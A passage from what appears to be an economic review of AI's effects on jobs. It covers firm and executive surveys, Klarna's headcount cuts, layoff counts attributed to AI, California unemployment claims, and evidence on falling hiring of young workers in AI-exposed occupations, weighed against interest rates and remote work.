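Adoption has kept rising since. Under the new question, the national Census rate rose from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the two weeks to October 4, 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Large firms are still much more likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the six most recent surveys and got 40.7 percent for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.3 percent for those with one to four. Future figures may again not be comparable with earlier ones, because an executive order led the Bureau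 to reword its question on October 19. The Bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and notes that this used to be called AI.

### What firms report about jobs

All of these rates count a firm as a user however little it uses AI. In the Census supplement, 57 percent of users had AI in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Such light use is unlikely to have changed many firms' headcount.

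The Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over the last six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 2.3 percent said AI had increased it, 2.0 percent said AI had decreased it, and 95.7 percent said it had not changed. Two years earlier, the shares were 2.8, 2.6 and 94.6 percent. These must be shares of AI users, because 5.4 percent reported an effect in the first round, when only about 5 percent of all firms used AI. Because more firms now use AI, the share of all US firms reporting an AI-related cut rose from roughly one in 770 to one in 280 between the two rounds, though part of that rise comes from the broader definition of use.

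The same supplement asked what AI did to employees' tasks. Bonney and colleagues report that 66 percent of firms using AI used it only to augment tasks. Tabarrok reports that 44 percent said it supplemented an employee's work, 10 percent that it performed a task an employee used to do, and 11 percent that it introduced a task nobody had been doing. These figures are consistent only if the 66 percent leaves out the many firms that reported no effect on tasks. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71 percent had replaced only a small number, but the share reporting a large number rose from 2.4 to 7.1 percent in two years.

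In Bonney and colleagues' regressions, firms that used AI in more business functions, or invested more in changing their operations for it, were more likely to report a fall in employment. This can be true even though few AI users cut jobs overall, because a rare event can still be much more common in one group than in another. By the study's figures, about 570 of every 1,000 firms that use AI use it in three or fewer functions, and about 20 of the 1,000 cut jobs. If six of those 20 were among the 570 light users and 14 were among the other 430, then 1.1 percent of light users and 3.3 percent of heavier users would have cut jobs. Heavier users would be three times as likely to cut jobs, although 98 percent of all the firms would have cut none.

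Augmentation can also lead to job cuts when demand is inelastic, so a manager could truthfully report both that AI only supplements employees' work and that the firm now employs fewer people.

The regressions showed no significant link between employees' use of AI and job cuts after controlling for functional use and investment. A plausible reason is that a firm can't easily turn scattered time savings into a smaller payroll. Suppose ten employees each save two hours a week by drafting emails with a chatbot. The firm has saved half a job's worth of hours, but it still needs all ten employees. A firm that reorganizes its accounts department so that AI processes every invoice, however, may need one fewer clerk. In Tabarrok's figures, 64 percent of adopters had changed nothing about the business in order to use AI, and only 15 percent had built new workflows. If this explanation is right, job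 cuts will become more common as more firms reorganize.

The link might also have other causes. A firm that already planned to shrink may invest in AI to manage with fewer people. A large firm can use AI in more functions, and because it has more jobs, it is more likely to report losing at least some. Financial trouble is a less convincing explanation, because firms that used AI more broadly also tended to report better commercial performance.

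### What executives expect

In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, more than 90 percent of executives said AI had not changed employment at their firm over the past three years. The estimated average effect on employment was −0.14 percent in the United Kingdom, −0.09 percent in the United States, +0.07 percent in Germany and +0.32 percent in Australia.

The executives expected AI to have more effect on employment over the next three years. Sixty-three percent expected no effect, 18 percent expected AI to reduce employment by less than 5 percent, and 8 percent expected a larger reduction. On average, they expected a fall of 0.7 percent, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. British executives expected an average fall of 1.4 percent, compared with 0.8 percent when executives there answered the same question less than a year earlier. A subsample of the British firms that expected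 cuts said about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people.

These averages are rough because the executives chose from five ranges instead of giving numbers. Yotzov and colleagues assumed that "more than 5 percent" meant 7.5 percent. If the executives expecting large cuts had 15 percent in mind, the average would be about −1.3 percent instead of −0.7. The question also covers only existing firms, so it misses any jobs that new firms create.

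Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked 734 US financial executives about a shorter period. They reported that AI had practically no effect on headcount in 2025. Executives at firms with 500 or more employees expected AI to cut employment by 0.7 percent in 2026, while those at smaller firms expected it to raise employment by less than 0.1 percent. Weighted to match the US economy, the answers imply a loss of about 502,000 jobs, or less than 0.4 percent of the workforce, with a margin of error from 262,000 to 741,000. More than half of the loss would come from high-skill services, and another fifth from finance.

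The executives expected bigger changes in the kinds of work people do. They expected routine clerical workers' share of staff to fall by more than two percentage points by 2028, mostly at large firms, and the share of engineers, data analysts and other technical staff to rise, mostly at small firms. The new technical jobs would therefore often be at different firms from the lost clerical jobs, and few clerks could move straight into them.

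Baslandze and colleagues also asked the executives to describe, in their own words, which roles AI would replace and which it would enhance. Half of them answered that it would replace none. For each occupation, the economists divided the number of firms that mentioned replacement by the number that mentioned enhancement. The ratio was 2.0 for office and administrative support, meaning twice as many firms mentioned replacement as enhancement. It was 0.8 for business and financial jobs, 0.6 for computer jobs, 0.5 for legal jobs and 0.1 for management. This ranking is consistent with AI replacing clerical workers and augmenting most professionals, but the respondents were managers themselves and may have been slow to see their own jobs as replaceable.

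### Can a manager know, and would they say?

Managers are worth surveying because they can separate AI's effect on staffing from other causes. Payroll records show that a firm shrank but not whether the reason was AI, high interest rates or a lost customer, which the people who made the decision may know. Executives also forecast their own business well. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives' year-ahead forecasts of sales and employment closely matched what happened at their firms.

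That record shows only that executives can predict how many people they will employ. To report AI's effect, they also need to know how many they would have employed without it, and nobody can check that estimate against later headcounts. Suppose a firm has 100 employees and would have grown to 104 without AI. It uses AI to handle the extra work and stays at 100. Its manager sees the same headcount as last year and answers "no change", although AI has reduced employment by about 4 percent. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption* describes much the same situation at firms in its district, where AI helps existing staff produce more and most firms expect little change in staffing.

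Managers are even less able to see how AI used elsewhere affects their own firm. If a rival uses AI to cut its prices and takes a tenth of a firm's customers, the firm's manager will probably blame weak sales for the layoffs that follow. The survey answers therefore have the same missing intercept as the comparisons between firms.

Some evidence suggests that executives also misjudge AI's effects inside their own firms. Baslandze and colleagues asked executives how much AI had raised output per worker, and separately how much it had changed revenue and employment. For 2025, the direct answers averaged a gain of 1.8 percent, but the answers on revenue and employment implied only 0.6 percent. The researchers think the gap probably exists because better work takes time to bring in revenue, but optimism would produce the same gap. Mark Ma reports in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't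 boosted productivity* (2026) that managers' optimism about AI has no measurable link to productivity.

In these surveys, executives' limited knowledge is probably a bigger problem than dishonesty. They have less reason to misstate their views to a central bank than to investors, because nobody publishes their survey answers under the firm's name. Still, some may overstate future job cuts because they have promised savings from AI, or understate them because they worry about morale. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) reports that US executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 1.2 percent over three years, while US employees expected it to add 0.5 percent. The executives' forecast deserves more weight because they know more about hiring plans, but they have no such advantage in judging how capable AI will be in 2028.

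A better test compares each firm's payroll with its own earlier growth. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) did this in Denmark and found that small firms that adopted AI fell below their earlier growth trend because they hired less. A manager could easily report this kind of change as no effect.

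## When companies say AI let them cut staff, what happened?

Most managers say in anonymous surveys that AI has not changed their headcount, yet a growing number of companies publicly credit it with large job cuts. The best-documented case is the Swedish payments company Klarna, whose staff has roughly halved since 2022. AI probably explains only part of the reduction.

### Klarna

Klarna, which lets shoppers pay in installments, launched a customer-service assistant built on OpenAI's models in February 2024. In its first month the assistant handled two-thirds of the company's service chats, the work of 700 full-time agents according to Contrary Research. In December 2024 the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that Klarna had stopped hiring a year earlier because AI was doing the work of hundreds of staff. Headcount had fallen 22 percent to 3,500 in that time, according to Fortune's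 *Klarna stopped all hiring a year ago to replace workers with AI* (2024), mostly because Klarna did not replace people who left.

Banking Dive reports exact headcounts from Klarna's IPO filing, and the newsletter Fintech Takes gives Klarna's customer service and operations costs. Stock Analysis' *Klarna Group plc (KLAR)* gives a later headcount.

| Date | Employees | Change since previous row | Service and operations costs for the year |
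|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 5,527 | | $287 million |
| End of 2023 | 4,352 | −21% | $240 million |
| End of 2024 | 3,422 | −21% | $203 million |
| September 2025 | 2,907 | −15% | |

The timing does not fit Klarna's explanation well. Klarna lost 2,105 jobs in 2023 and 2024, 1,175 of them in 2023, before the assistant existed and mostly before the hiring freeze. Service costs fell 16 percent in 2023 and 15 percent in 2024, so the assistant's launch did not speed up the savings. Klarna had begun working with OpenAI in 2023 and may have saved some labor with other tools, but it had some other reason to shrink, since its workforce was already falling by a fifth a year.

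Bad headcount data can make AI look like a much better explanation for Klarna's job losses. Stock Analysis lists 5,545 employees at the end of 2023, about 1,200 more than the filing. By that figure, Klarna lost 2,123 jobs in 2024, the assistant's first year, instead of 930.

The figure of 700 agents also needs careful interpretation, because many of the people who answer Klarna's customers work for outside contractors. Klarna still used a few thousand of these agents in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. Contractors' agents probably did much of the work that the assistant took over, and their job losses would not appear in the table.

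In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said Klarna had paid too much attention to cost and the result was "lower quality". He said customers would always be able to reach a person. Klarna began testing a new group of remote agents who choose when to log in, much as Uber drivers do. The reversal was limited, because Siemiatkowski hoped the new agents would eventually replace the outsourced ones, so they were not taking work back from the chatbot. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna would still not replace employees who left.

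Klarna's headcount kept falling, and by the end of 2025 it was 49 percent lower than at the end of 2022, while revenue was 104 percent higher. Revenue per employee had risen to 3.6 times its 2022 level, which Klarna (2026) credited to AI. That increase is far larger than the gains in most workplace experiments, so helping staff work faster cannot account for all of it. Part of it must come from Klarna's rapid expansion in longer-term loans and banking, because a lender can make larger loans without adding staff in proportion.

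The smaller payroll also didn't make Klarna reliably profitable. The company earned $21 million in 2024 but was losing money again in the third quarter of 2026, although the loss was narrowing and revenue was up 12 percent from a year earlier, according to Retail-News' *Payment* (2026).

### Cuts planned for 2030

The results of the most prominent announcement of late 2026 are not yet known. In November the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. The Chinese financial news site 中财网, in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), reports that the company plans to do this through automation, and that the insurer Allstate plans to shrink its workforce as part of an AI efficiency program. The same article lists Block, Snap and Atlassian among the technology companies that cited AI for large layoffs earlier in the year.

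Procter & Gamble's plan to cut product supply jobs over four years shows how loosely people use the term "AI layoffs". Product supply is largely making and moving goods, where a firm can save labor with robots and conventional software as well as with language models. Four years is also long enough for much of the reduction to come from retirements and resignations rather than layoffs.

### How many layoffs do employers blame on AI?

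The usual source is Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs. It counts the job cuts US employers announce and sorts them by the employer's stated reason. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, gives the totals, and 中财网 relays the firm's counts for AI. The AI figures for 2025 and October in this table are calculated from the growth rates in the 中财网 article.

| Period | Announced cuts | Attributed to AI | Share |
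|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 1,170,821 | about 54,800 | 5% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | about 1,300 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

Employers have attributed 214,218 job cuts to AI since Challenger began tracking it as a reason in 2023, two-thirds of them in the first 11 months of 2026. In November, only market and economic conditions, at 33 percent, accounted for more cuts than AI.

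A jump from 3 to 28 percent in one month suggests that a few large announcements drive the monthly figures. Consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, the most for that industry since at least 2012, and employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, announced 15,790. Much of the month's AI total therefore probably comes from one company's four-year plan. Insurers announced a record 5,711 cuts. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, says in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that the change is in "who is citing it", now that consumer-goods makers and insurers have joined technology companies in citing AI.

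The 21 percent for 2026 is a share of announced cuts, and employers never announce most layoffs. Challenger counts an average of 63,000 announced cuts a month nationwide, while workers in California alone file around 160,000 initial claims for unemployment benefits a month, judging by figures in California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026). California has about a ninth of US jobs. If other states had claims in proportion, the roughly 13,000 cuts a month that employers attribute to AI would equal about 1 percent of claims nationwide.

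State layoff notices are the other public record. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act and similar state laws require larger employers to give notice before a mass layoff. Blake (2026), in *List of companies laying off employees in December*, reports that the notices for December 2026 cover more than 4,000 workers, including 2,346 at Dreyer's Grand Ice Cream and 875 at Comcast. The notices are good evidence of where and when people will lose their jobs but less useful for finding out why, so researchers who want to know whether AI was involved usually have to turn to the company's own statements and the press.

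### Too much blame or too little?

Critics call it "AI-washing" when a company blames AI for cuts it would have made anyway. A company that has overhired or has weak sales may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. Klarna made its strongest claims about AI in the two years before it went public, when it had good reason to look like a technology leader.

*What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), concludes that AI automation may explain some narrow layoffs, while others look like a correction of pandemic over-hiring or a way to free up cash for AI investment. It cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has accused technology companies of AI-washing, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who calls AI the "silver bullet excuse" for cuts at overstaffed companies. Both make money from AI and would benefit if the public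 worried less about it, so their word alone shouldn't count for much.

Cutting staff to pay for AI differs from AI-washing. A company that dismisses 500 people to buy computing power can truthfully say that AI caused the layoffs, but AI is not doing those people's work. If the company still needs the work done, it will have to hire again.

Challenger's own numbers give some support to the skeptics. Cuts attributed to AI rose by about 88,000 between the first 11 months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. Until November most of the companies citing AI were in technology, yet that industry's total announced cuts, for all reasons, rose by only 25,000. So technology companies must have announced fewer cuts for other reasons. Those other causes may have faded just as AI began to replace people, but it seems at least as likely that some companies gave a new reason for cuts they would have made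 anyway.

Challenger and the labor-data company Lightcast say in HRD America's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that a layoff plan that cites AI should name the work that AI changes. This is a reasonable test for telling the cases apart. Klarna meets it for customer service, where it said what work the assistant did and how much. For the rest of its reduction, it gave little more than a general statement about efficiency.

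But the counts can also be too low. A company that worries about its reputation with customers or staff may not mention AI, and it may not need to lay anyone off. Human resources executives say that AI's effects are easier to see in merged roles and in hiring that never happens than in layoffs, according to SIEPR. Klarna is again the best example, though an unusual one because it publicized what it was doing, and a company that didn't could shrink in the same way without outsiders noticing.

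### Unemployment claims in California

Researchers can avoid relying on companies' explanations by looking at who loses their job. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) did this with the state's benefit records in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*. People who file a claim choose their old occupation from a list, and the researchers gave each occupation an AI exposure score. They called the top quarter of scores high exposure, a group that includes software developers and customer-service representatives.

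Across the state, the researchers found no statistically significant increase in the share of claims from high-exposure jobs, which was 27.8 percent in 2017–2019 and 30.3 percent in 2023–2025. The tracker's October 2026 figures also show no surge, with about 49,800 high-exposure claims a month, slightly fewer than in September. Nationally, the unemployment rate has risen slightly less since 2022 among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI (0.77 percentage points) than among the least exposed fifth (0.85 points), according to SIEPR.

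Graduates are the exception. Among people with a bachelor's degree, monthly claims from high-exposure jobs rose from about 13,000 in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to more than 22,000 in July 2023. By May 2026 they had fallen to about 16,000, still above both the November 2022 and pre-pandemic levels. Claims from graduates in low-exposure jobs rose less. High-exposure claims also rose by more than half in the San Francisco Bay Area, and sharply in the information and professional services industries.

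AI is a poor explanation for the peak, which came eight months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms were using the technology and technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring. In the Bay Area, the average AI exposure of people filing claims had started to climb months before ChatGPT existed. The higher level in 2025 and 2026 is harder to attribute to the pandemic. Hyman and colleagues treat it as a possible early sign of AI's effects, but not as proof, since they don't know which employers had adopted AI. Even if AI caused the whole difference between 13,000 and 16,000 claims a month, that would be only about 2 percent of all initial claims in the state.

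To check that the method could detect AI layoffs, the researchers picked six large employers that had announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025. They took the layoff dates from WARN notices and the reasons from company statements and news coverage. Before the layoffs, former employees of the six companies together filed about 100 claims a week. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs and stayed high for weeks, and high-exposure workers filed a disproportionate share of them. Roughly 58 percent of the people affected filed within ten weeks.

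So the announced layoffs did happen, but this doesn't show that AI caused them. The researchers found the employers on a list of technology layoffs, and technology companies employ a lot of people in high-exposure jobs. If those companies cut staff because of high interest rates, the spike would look much the same.

Benefit claims, like Challenger's counts, don't capture hiring freezes, but they show that AI has not yet caused mass layoffs in California. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports that economists at Goldman Sachs think the same is true of the whole country, though they expect AI to displace more workers after 2027.

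### Proposals to make companies report

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, proposed by Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley, would require major companies to report AI-related layoffs to the US Labor Department. It was still a proposal in mid-2026, when the International Center for Law & Economics' *The AI Jobs Panic Is Still Waiting on the Evidence* described it. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order giving the state's labor agency 180 days to recommend changes to California's WARN law to address AI. The order creates no new enforceable rights, according to HRD America's *Is California a preview of what AI does*.

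Mandatory reports would cover companies that now don't report. But they would still depend on each employer's judgment of what it would have done without AI. A rule limited to layoffs would also have missed most of what Klarna did in 2024.

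## Are young workers losing ground in the jobs AI can do?

Layoff notices and benefit claims do not count people whom companies never hired. But if many companies hire less in the same occupations, those occupations should end up with fewer young workers, because most people in their early twenties got their jobs recently. US payroll records show this pattern in the occupations most exposed to AI. Economists disagree about how much of it AI has caused.

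### How large is the gap?

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025, updated August 2026), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers. They followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms, so that a new client's staff would not look like new hiring. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in each month from January 2021 to June 2026. The economists sorted occupations into fifths by AI exposure, using scores from Eloundou and colleagues.

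Across all ages, employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore have about 19 percent fewer young workers than they would if they had kept pace with the rest (89/110 ≈ 0.81). That shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025.

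Experienced workers show no comparable gap. In the two most exposed fifths, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent. A slump in the industries that employ many exposed workers should have hurt these older workers too.

The 19 percent gap could reflect lost jobs, young workers switching occupations, or both, so it does not mean that a fifth of young people's jobs in the exposed occupations have disappeared. Of every 100 young workers in the data in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and 43 were in the others. By June 2026 the numbers were about 51 and 47. If the exposed occupations would otherwise have grown by 10 percent, as the others did, they would have 63 young workers, so 12 jobs are missing. But a graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a less exposed job instead, which lowers one number and raises the other.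 If such switching explained the whole divergence, both groups would have shrunk by 2 percent without it, to about 56 and 42. Five people changing occupation would then produce the same 19 percent gap without reducing total employment. This is the missing intercept problem between occupations instead of firms. The truth is probably somewhere between the two cases, since total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by 2 percent while employment in every older group grew.

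### Fewer hires

Young workers in exposed occupations are not losing their jobs more often. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that since 2022, separation rates for young workers have fallen in the least exposed occupations and by at least as much in the most exposed. But hiring rates fell further in the exposed occupations. Hosseini and Lichtinger found the same pattern in junior jobs at firms that adopted generative AI.

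A fall in hiring reduces the number of young workers first, even if employers have nothing against them. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet) illustrates this with an imaginary occupation that has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. Employers hire and dismiss nobody for a year. By the end, there are no 22-year-olds left, so the group aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by 25 percent. Every older group is the same size as before, because as many people have aged into it as out of it. A freeze on all hiring because of high interest rates would therefore produce much the same age pattern as giving junior workers' work to AI.

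The example also shows that a modest change in hiring could produce the gap. If the same occupation cut its yearly hiring of 22-year-olds by 19 percent and held it at that level, then without laying anyone off it would have 19 percent fewer workers aged 22 to 25 after four years.

Whether hiring fell evenly across ages depends on the data used. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that advertisements for junior and senior jobs in the most exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel after spring 2022. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, used online résumés to count actual hires in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. From 2023 to 2025, entry-level hires were 14 to 29 percent below their pre-pandemic average, depending on the country, while senior hires were 5 to 21 percent above it. These figures cover all occupations, but they are hard to reconcile with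 a general hiring freeze. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree, where hiring depends less on each year's graduates.

### Automating and complementary use

If AI is behind the fall, the fall should be steepest in jobs where AI does the work itself. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with Anthropic's records of how people use Claude, which classify conversations by whether Claude completes a task (automating) or helps a person with it (complementary). They scored each occupation on its overall Claude use, the share that was automating and the share that was complementary, and entered all three scores in one regression.

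AI use was associated with slower employment growth for young workers only when it automated work. In occupations one standard deviation higher in automating use, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points more slowly. The gap was 4 points for ages 26 to 30 and nearly zero for workers over 40. Complementary use had no clear relation to young workers' employment and was associated with about 2 points faster growth for workers aged 41 to 49.

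This is the study's best evidence for substitution, because there is no obvious reason why interest rates or remote work would hurt young workers only in the occupations where people use Claude to automate. The evidence is still indirect, because the automation score comes from Claude's users in general, and nobody knows whether the firms in the payroll data use AI in that way. The result for complementary use is also weaker. Young workers' employment did not consistently rise or fall with complementary use in the March 2025 usage data, and the pattern is mixed in newer data too. The link between automation and slower employment growth appears in both.

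### Do other records agree?

ADP's payroll clients are not a random sample of employers. The data include few firms with under ten employees, and using a fixed set of firms excludes startups that began hiring after 2021. Several researchers have looked for the same pattern in other data.

Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used US government records that link workers to their employers. The records don't list occupations, so Tucker sorted combinations of industry and state, such as insurance in Ohio, by AI exposure. In the most exposed fifth, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell 12 percent, after statistical adjustments, over the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries held steady. As in the ADP data, the main cause was a drop in hiring. The pattern appeared in most sectors, although a few dominate the most exposed fifth.

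Tucker also reports that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025. But the rate is hires divided by employment, so it can recover even when firms hire fewer young people than before. If a group of 100 workers normally gains 20 hires a year, its rate is 20 percent. If employment then falls to 88, about 18 hires bring the rate back to 20 percent.

Household survey data also show a decline, but a smaller one. In *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, Dallas Fed economists Atkinson and Yamco used the Current Population Survey, a US government survey of around 100,000 people. The most exposed third of occupations accounted for 16.4 percent of employment among 20- to 24-year-olds in November 2022 and 15.5 percent in September 2025. Fewer young people moved directly into exposed jobs from outside the labor force, for example from college, while layoffs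 did not rise. Atkinson and Yamco calculate that even if everyone missing from these jobs had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

They also explain why unemployment statistics may miss the problem. The survey records an unemployed person's last occupation. If a computer science graduate never finds work as a programmer and last worked as a cashier, the survey counts them as an unemployed cashier. California's data on benefit claims have the same limitation.

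Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their ADP payroll data with the American Community Survey, a much larger government survey, and this comparison is the least favorable to their study. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the ADP data grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth. In the survey, it grew only 2.2 points less, with a margin of error from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more. The two sources nearly agree in professional services, information and finance, with gaps of 23.1 and 21.3 points. In education, health care and public administration, the ADP data show a gap of 7.4 points, while in the survey employment grew 24.5 points more for exposed young workers than for unexposed ones.

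Part of this disagreement may come from a 2024 change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey's answers. Without weights, the overall gap is 4.7 points, still about a third of the gap in the ADP data. Some young people may also have found office jobs at employers outside the ADP sample, such as hospitals, public agencies and new firms. The loss of entry-level work in white-collar industries therefore looks real, but the 19 percent figure is probably too large for the whole country.

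### Evidence from other countries

*Generative AI*, a Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that since late 2022 French firms have cut permanent hires of young people more in occupations where AI can do or assist the tasks. French job seekers usually want permanent contracts because they are much harder to end than temporary ones. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) puts the fall in junior hiring at 28 percent in office occupations, and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. Contract terminations fell too, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that reported intensive AI use and other firms. According to Gizmodo, an Irish government report also concludes that AI has affected hiring and entry more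 than existing workers' jobs.

Canadian data offer less support for the AI explanation. Total employment there rose between November 2022 and December 2025 in both exposed and unexposed occupations. Growth was slower for younger workers, but it was also slower for less educated workers, who tend to have less exposed jobs. Employment in Quebec's vulnerable occupations has stagnated since late 2022, which Institut du Québec (2026) attributes to the rapid rise in interest rates and, more recently, trade tensions.

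A fall in hiring across many countries at once doesn't show that AI was the cause, because most of them also raised interest rates and adopted remote work in the same few years. Output is more informative. Insee (2026), France's statistical office, reports that employment in computer programming has declined over two years in both France and the United States while the industry's value added has risen, and that young entrants seem to have borne most of the decline. If programming firms had cut hiring because customers were buying less, value added should have fallen too. AI better explains why output rose with fewer workers, though another possible explanation is that firms had hired too many people in 2021.

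### Testing the rival explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the main alternative explanations by comparing occupations that are similar in other respects. The table shows the percentage-point difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, from November 2022 to June 2026. The ranges are based on the study's standard errors. For this analysis, they used firms with continuous records since 2018 so that they could also examine earlier trends.

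| What the comparison holds constant | Estimated gap | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 | −25 to −9 |
| Share of job advertisements that offer remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| Interest rates, remote-work advertisements and college share | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

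Only education changes the estimate much. However, each row is only as reliable as its measure of the rival explanation, and some of the measures are crude.

### Interest rates

Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, think the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases explain the pattern better than AI does. The Fed began raising rates in March 2022, at the fastest pace in four decades. Job advertisements in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released, and then fell sharply. About 38 percent of workers in that fifth are in information, finance or professional and technical services, compared with under 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. The two economists consider these industries especially sensitive to the cost of capital.

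They also argue that AI could not have caused the decline so quickly. The first version of the Stanford study recorded a fall in employment among software engineers and customer-service workers aged 22 to 25, and almost half of that fall had happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not release its business version of ChatGPT, with guarantees about data security, until that August.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, are mostly not the ones most exposed to AI. As the table shows, controlling for this sensitivity barely changes the gap. But their measure of sensitivity comes from interest-rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. It may not capture well how software companies reacted in 2022, when investors suddenly wanted profits instead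 of growth.

A better reply is that the gap kept widening after interest rates peaked and came down. *'It's not going away'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations fell by 2.8 percent in the year to April 2024 and by roughly 4 percent a year after that. A shock from 2022 should fade, whereas AI has become more capable and more widely used. Tucker estimates that interest-rate shocks could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young workers' employment through mid-2025.

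But the critics are probably right about the first year. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for everything that affected a whole firm at a given time, the decline became significant only in 2024. They concede that at least part of the earlier fall had other causes. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they report that these firm-level estimates still point in the same direction but have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

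### Remote work

The office jobs that AI can help with are largely the ones that people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler ranked 683 occupations by AI exposure and by the share of job ads offering remote work, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.77. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom. A study that looks only at AI exposure may therefore attribute the effects of remote work to AI.

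Remote work could plausibly hurt beginners. A new graduate's work is often worth less than their salary in the first year, and an employer accepts that because the graduate will learn from colleagues and become useful. If colleagues work from home, teaching takes more of their time and the graduate learns more slowly, so the employer has more reason to hire someone with experience.

Lambert and Schindler tried to separate the effects of AI and remote work using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from 2017 to 2025. When they tested each explanation alone, the junior share of new hires fell after 2022 by an extra 1.34 percentage points in occupations one standard deviation higher in AI exposure, and by an extra 1.69 points in those one standard deviation higher in remote work. They then put both in the same regression to estimate the effect of each with the other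 held constant. The AI effect fell to 0.41 points, while the remote-work effect fell only to 1.42.

Lambert and Schindler also compared individual employers. Firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 or 2022 later reduced the junior share of their hires, or of their advertisements, by about 1 to 1.3 percentage points more than firms that had a similar mix of occupations but had not advertised remote jobs. This test uses actual adoption of remote work, but the study had no comparable measure of which firms adopted AI.

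*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel et al., 2026) gives an even larger role to remote work. Unemployment among US college graduates under 29 rose from an average of 3.1 percent in 2017–2019 to 3.7 percent in 2022–2025, and the paper attributes 64 percent of the increase through 2024 to remote work. At one Fortune 500 company, software engineers who sat near their teammates received more feedback on their work, and young engineers benefited most. The company hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed. After the offices reopened, it went back to hiring beginners, except for teams spread over several locations. Interest rates or AI would have affected both kinds of team, so this is good evidence that distance between teammates affects the hiring of beginners, at least for programmers at one company.

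Yet when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to the payroll data, the AI gap fell only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. They also found slower growth among exposed young workers in jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller, receptionist and file clerk. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a falling junior share.

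The two teams used different data and definitions, which could explain this. Lambert and Schindler took most of their hiring data from LinkedIn profiles and defined a junior by job title and work history. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payrolls and defined a junior by age. If firms renamed their entry-level positions or filled them with slightly more experienced 24-year-olds, only the first measure would show a fall. Nobody has yet applied both definitions to the same workers.

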